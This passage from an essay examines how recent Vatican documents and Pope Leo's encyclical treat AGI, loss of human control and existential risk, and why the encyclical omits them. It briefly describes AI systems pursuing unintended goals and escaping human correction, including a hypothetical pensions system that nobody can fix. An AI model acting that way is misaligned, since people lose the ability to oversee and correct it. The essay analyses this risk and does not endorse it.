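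Their argument for the danger is thin, however, with a single step from small weapons to large ones. The usual argument is that a system may pursue goals its makers did not intend, and it applies just as well to a system built to manage a supply chain. A company that makes no weapons could reasonably conclude that paragraph 101 does not apply to it.

In the next paragraph, the dicasteries also give the danger lower priority, calling the risks from AI itself "theoretical" and people with malicious intentions the more pressing concern. They write that AI is an extension of human power "like any tool", and that history gives plenty of warning about what people do with power. Many of the Catholics who worry about AI would agree about the history. But the researchers in the previous paragraph feared that AI could threaten humanity by its own actions, which a tool that merely extends human power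 does not do.

In paragraph 103, the dicasteries ask people to take "a clear stand" against every use of technology that inherently threatens human life and dignity, to keep humanity from destroying itself. If superintelligence inherently threatens human life, then Catholics must oppose it, and Benanti's prohibition follows almost directly. The dicasteries do not say whether it does. They apply the principle mainly to military uses of AI, which they want held to the highest level of ethical scrutiny.

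The document mentions AGI only outside its discussion of existential risk. In paragraph 9 the dicasteries report that some people fear AGI and superintelligence could one day "eclipse the human person", while others welcome the prospect. In paragraph 104 they use AGI to introduce the warning about idolatry. They discuss both AGI and the survival of humanity, but they never ask whether AGI could kill everyone.

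*Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 110 that the effects of AI are not always predictable at the start, and that society should respond as those effects become clearer. That is sensible for a chatbot that harms teenagers, because lawmakers can see the harm and restrict the product. It would work badly for a loss of control, because people would find out what the system does only once they could no longer correct it.

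In a footnote, the dicasteries cite about a hundred pages of *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, the book by Green's research group, for the theological foundations of human intelligence, not for existential risk. They attribute the worry about humanity's survival to AI researchers and name no theologian who shares it.

### The theologians on AGI

The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (March 2026) presents AGI itself as the source of danger. The theologians describe AGI as a future technology that could replace "all computational and operational aspects of human intelligence". They write that if people knowingly let parts of their intelligence weaken, AGI could have profound consequences "that risk escaping human control". Some people therefore expect that society will ask AI to manage the problems AI has created, and that nobody will be able to reverse the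 process.

Suppose a ministry lets an AI system run its pensions, and over ten years the officials who understood the rules retire. When payments start to go wrong, nobody left can find the fault, so the ministry asks the system to repair itself. This is a passive loss of control, which can happen even if the machine has no will. It is close to Green's warning that people let their backup systems decay.

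The passage therefore contains a short argument as well as a mention, and a Thomist can easily accept it. The nine theologians who prepared the text included an English Dominican, Simon Francis Gaine, but none of the six Catholic writers. The full Commission approved the text unanimously.

The International Theological Commission is less convincing about when AGI might arrive. Its members think future quantum processors will make AGI possible by providing very high computing speeds. But today's leading AI systems run on conventional chips, and the companies trying to build AGI are not waiting for quantum ones. Anyone who believed that AGI depended on quantum processors would naturally think it distant, and the theologians call the goal "still far off". In the next sentence, though, they allow that it may be either a distant dream or "an imminent innovation".

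They also criticize the "intense race" to get from self-improving systems to AGI, which they say people sometimes pursue without the caution that comes from recognizing limits. But they do not ask anyone to leave the race or slow it down, or governments to regulate it. They turn instead to what AGI can teach people about the uniqueness of human intelligence. That focus is reasonable for a commission on Christian anthropology, but it gives readers who are alarmed by the race no action to call for.

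The Commission only advises the pope, but Gallagher noted in Commonweal that its official publications tend to be "a reliable indicator" of what a pope is about to teach. Readers could soon check this against Leo's first encyclical, which had not yet been published when Gallagher wrote.

### Loss of control in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo deals with AI most directly in paragraphs 97 to 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he does not mention AGI, superintelligence or human extinction. The document is the most authoritative Church text on AI, but it contains less than the others about the fear that an AI system will itself escape control and end human life.

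He does accept some of the premises behind that fear. In paragraph 98 he observes that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built". Developers set up a framework in which the intelligence "grows" rather than designing every detail, and the system's internal representations and computational processes remain largely unknown, even to them. This is one of the main reasons alignment is difficult. Leo concludes that more scientific research is urgently needed, together with moral and spiritual discernment.

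In paragraph 107 he discusses alignment by name, but he is worried about a different problem, that the people who control AI could impose their own moral vision on everyone else. He calls alignment the "moralization of machines" and thinks it is not enough. He writes that making AI more moral does not solve the problem if that morality is "determined by a few". He wants people to be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and to hold them to shared standards of social justice.

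Leo worries that a company will succeed in giving its values to a machine, while a safety researcher worries that the company will try and fail. If nobody understands the internal workings of these systems, as Leo says, then nobody, including the company that trained a system, can be sure which moral vision it has absorbed. Even if a parliament held an exemplary debate, chose the best values available and instructed developers to use them, the developers would still have to get those values into the machine. Leo provides both parts of this argument, nine paragraphs apart, but does not connect them.

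He also says in paragraph 97 that he wants to ensure human intelligence always guides technical innovation and sets its limits. Anyone who fears losing control of AI would say the same. But he states this as an aim and does not discuss how a machine might prevent it.

### Agency and the race for power

Leo says much more about the surrender of human decisions to machines, which troubles Benanti most. In paragraph 102 he warns that institutions may fully delegate decisions about jobs, credit, public services and even reputations to systems that lack mercy and the hope that people can change. In the next paragraph he argues that if an algorithm selects who is worthy and nobody is responsible for the judgment, both empathy and political responsibility disappear. The people it excludes also find it hard to object, because the decision looks neutral.

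Leo follows this argument with a demand that responsibility be clear at every stage, from design to use, so that somebody must always justify a decision, monitor it and put right any harm. Here the encyclical's mention, argument and demand all concern the same danger. But that danger is quite different from the superintelligence Benanti fears, because Leo is describing banks and welfare offices that already use AI.

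In paragraph 104 Leo moves further towards Benanti's position. He denies that AI is morally neutral, since every tool embodies choices about what to measure and what to ignore. A system that treats some lives as less worthy is not merely a tool "to be used well", because its design is already wrong. This contradicts Benanti's old comparison of AI to a club, which is good or bad depending on who swings it. A prohibition on superintelligence needs the same principle, that some systems are wrong to build no matter who uses them. Leo applies it to systems that exclude people, and somebody else would have to argue that it also covers systems nobody can control.

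The encyclical's best-known phrase, to "disarm" AI, refers to the race to build it. Leo explains in paragraph 110 that this means freeing AI from a mentality of armed competition, which is now economic and cognitive as well as military. He objects to a race for "ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets" driven by the desire for dominance, and wants to discredit the assumption "that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". In paragraph 200, he discusses the need to curb the arms race.

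Camosy's reading of "disarm" as a call to end the race between AI companies is therefore sound, but he wants to end it because of what the winner might build, while Leo is concerned with what the winner might do to everyone else. Leo writes that disarming technology means "preventing it from dominating humanity", and he explains that this means freeing technology from monopolies and opening it to debate, so he is describing domination by the owners of the technology rather than a machine takeover. Baggot's fear of what rival powers will do to keep up with each other is closer to the text than Camosy's fear of losing control.

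### Does Leo want AI to slow down?

Campaigners for a pause can quote Leo only with care, because he writes about slowing the adoption of AI rather than its development. In paragraph 106 he defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" as, at times, responsible care for the human family. Every hospital in Europe could take ten years to introduce AI while the laboratories went on training more powerful models as fast as they could. The slowdown that Anthropic called for in June, and that Green praised, concerned the laboratories.

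Paragraph 107 is broader. In it, Leo asks for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", to protect the ability of communities to take part and ask questions. He does not specify what should be slowed, so he may mean to include development.

When a delay should end depends on its purpose. A delay meant to let people have their say can end once they have had it, but one meant to avoid building something uncontrollable should last until somebody knows how to control it, however thorough the public discussion has been. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Benanti signed, includes both conditions. Leo's text supports the condition about public consent much better than the one about safety.

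In paragraph 106, the pope also demands rigorous evaluation, strong legal frameworks and independent oversight. These would help with almost any danger from AI, so they are weak evidence that he had a particular one in mind. A government that required companies by law to audit their hiring software could claim, with some justification, to have done what he asked, even though the law would do nothing about AGI.

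Leo does give Catholics a reason to care about the long run. In paragraphs 83 and 84, he writes that justice includes a responsibility toward future generations, and that progress is false if it compromises their living conditions. It would be strange to owe future people clean water and a stable climate but have no duty to ensure that they exist. Wygnanski and Riedener could build on these paragraphs, though Leo uses them to introduce integral ecology, the Church's term for treating care for the poor and care for the earth as one task.

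He also insists, in paragraph 126, that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He is probably rejecting the ambition to leave human nature behind, since the sentence completes a long discussion of transhumanism and posthumanism. Out of context it sounds like a ban on superintelligence, but in paragraph 99 he has already granted that AI often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computational capacity, and he calls the results beneficial. Whether a machine could surpass people in every practical task, and what they should do about it, is a separate question.

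### Why is the danger missing?

Readers who take existential risk seriously disagreed about what its absence from the encyclical meant. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, inferred that Pope Leo ignored the risk because he denied that AI is really intelligent. Levin regretted the omission but still found support in the encyclical for work on AGI safety. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute was among those who replied that a social encyclical has a different purpose.

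Häggström has some support in the text. Leo writes in paragraph 99 that AI systems "do not understand what they produce" and that their power "remains entirely tied to data processing". He begins the next paragraph by saying that this helps people understand why AI is a valuable tool that calls for vigilance. So Leo does move from what AI lacks to what it is for. The dangers he then lists arise because AI seems to understand but does not. People may rely on it too much, mistake its answers for objective ones or take its imitation of friendship for real friendship.

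But Leo's denial that machines understand cannot by itself explain why his encyclical leaves existential risk out of its treatment of AI, because *Antiqua et Nova* makes the same denial and still tells Catholics to take that risk seriously. The International Theological Commission also insisted that human intelligence is unique, yet it warned that AGI's consequences might escape control. The denial may have directed Leo's attention towards other dangers, but he could have included this one without changing anything in paragraph 99.

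Boyd's explanation fits how Leo describes his own task. In paragraph 97, Leo says he does not intend to treat AI comprehensively, since authoritative contributions already exist, some from within the Church. He warns at the start of paragraph 98 that any statement about AI may quickly go out of date, a belief that might well lead him to avoid forecasts about AGI. The Vatican also pointed out in its announcement that he had signed the letter on the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, which was about workers and their employers.

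Social encyclicals have dealt with catastrophe before, as *Pacem in Terris* did with nuclear war and *Laudato Si'* with damage to the environment. Leo himself devotes several paragraphs to transhumanism and posthumanism. He admits that such ideas "remain largely speculative", but discusses them because they shape the collective imagination and so influence social, economic and political choices. The pursuit of superintelligence influences those choices too, and companies are spending enormous sums on it, so by Leo's own standard it deserved at least a paragraph.

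Boyd is therefore right that the encyclical did not have to include existential risk, but the genre allowed it. The encyclical omits the subject, perhaps deliberately.

Levin's reading is sound if "support" means that the encyclical is useful to people who work on AGI safety. They can cite Leo on research into the workings of AI, on independent oversight and on the race between companies, but he doesn't say that AGI may come soon or that it might be dangerous. Levin's first request to the Vatican was that it accept that AGI is possible, and the encyclical's paragraphs on AI would not persuade a Catholic legislator who doubted this.

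### What the text reveals about its drafting

The Vatican does not publish drafts of encyclicals or say who worked on them, so outsiders cannot tell whether an early version of *Magnifica Humanitas* mentioned AGI. It is also not known whether Levin's letter, or advice from any of the six writers, reached the people who wrote the encyclical.

Leo's wording gives a few clues to his sources. In paragraph 118 he quotes a sentence about "human greatness and limitation" from the introduction to *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*. His account of AI's use of energy and water, in paragraph 101, follows paragraph 96 of *Antiqua et Nova* so closely that whoever wrote it must have worked from that document or from notes on it. The points come in nearly the same order, from carbon dioxide to large language models to the call for sustainable solutions that protect "our common home".

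The drafters used one document that warns of AGI escaping human control and another that says existential risk demands serious attention. The passage they borrowed from the second appears a page or so before that statement. It is hard to believe that nobody involved had read it. But different people may have drafted different passages, and someone looking for a paragraph on energy use does not necessarily read the one on weapons.

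This makes ignorance an unlikely explanation, but several others fit the text equally well. The drafters may have thought the warning too speculative for an encyclical, or thought that the earlier documents had dealt with it. They may have disagreed and dropped the subject. They may also have feared that newspapers would report on killer robots and ignore everything about workers and the poor.

The omission does not cancel what the dicasteries wrote in 2025. Leo refers readers to authoritative contributions from within the Church and gives no sign of wanting to withdraw any of them. A Catholic can still cite *Antiqua et Nova* for the view that existential risk deserves serious attention, but should add that this is the teaching of two Vatican departments, approved by a pope, and that the next pope did not repeat it in the paragraphs of his encyclical on AI.

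Gallagher's prediction in Commonweal was half right. The Commission's document indicated that Leo would write about transhumanism and human limits, and he even used its words, but it indicated nothing about AGI.

### From May to December 2026

Leo has since come closer to the subject in his speeches. In September he listed dangers from the misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, for the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. On 30 October he went beyond misuse, telling visiting scientists that reliability is worth more than power nobody can foresee or control.

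The remark is about the power of the system itself, and it gives a reason to prefer a weaker one. It would apply even to a superintelligence whose owners did not want to dominate anyone. On the same occasion he called for international institutions, which could either enforce a ban on superintelligence or merely inspect and advise.

The October visit also brought praise from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who commended the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" on AI, Catholic Culture reported. Tegmark has campaigned for years against the uncontrolled development of superintelligence, so he probably doesn't see the Vatican as an obstacle. But he was a co-host speaking about his partners and has an interest in presenting the Church as an ally, so his praise is better evidence of good relations than of what the Church teaches.

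An address to visitors has much less authority than an encyclical, but popes and their departments often draw on earlier speeches in later documents. Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". Seven months later the dicasteries quoted him in *Antiqua et Nova*, alongside a call to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons. Leo's sentence about systems that nobody can control could enter a later document in the same way.
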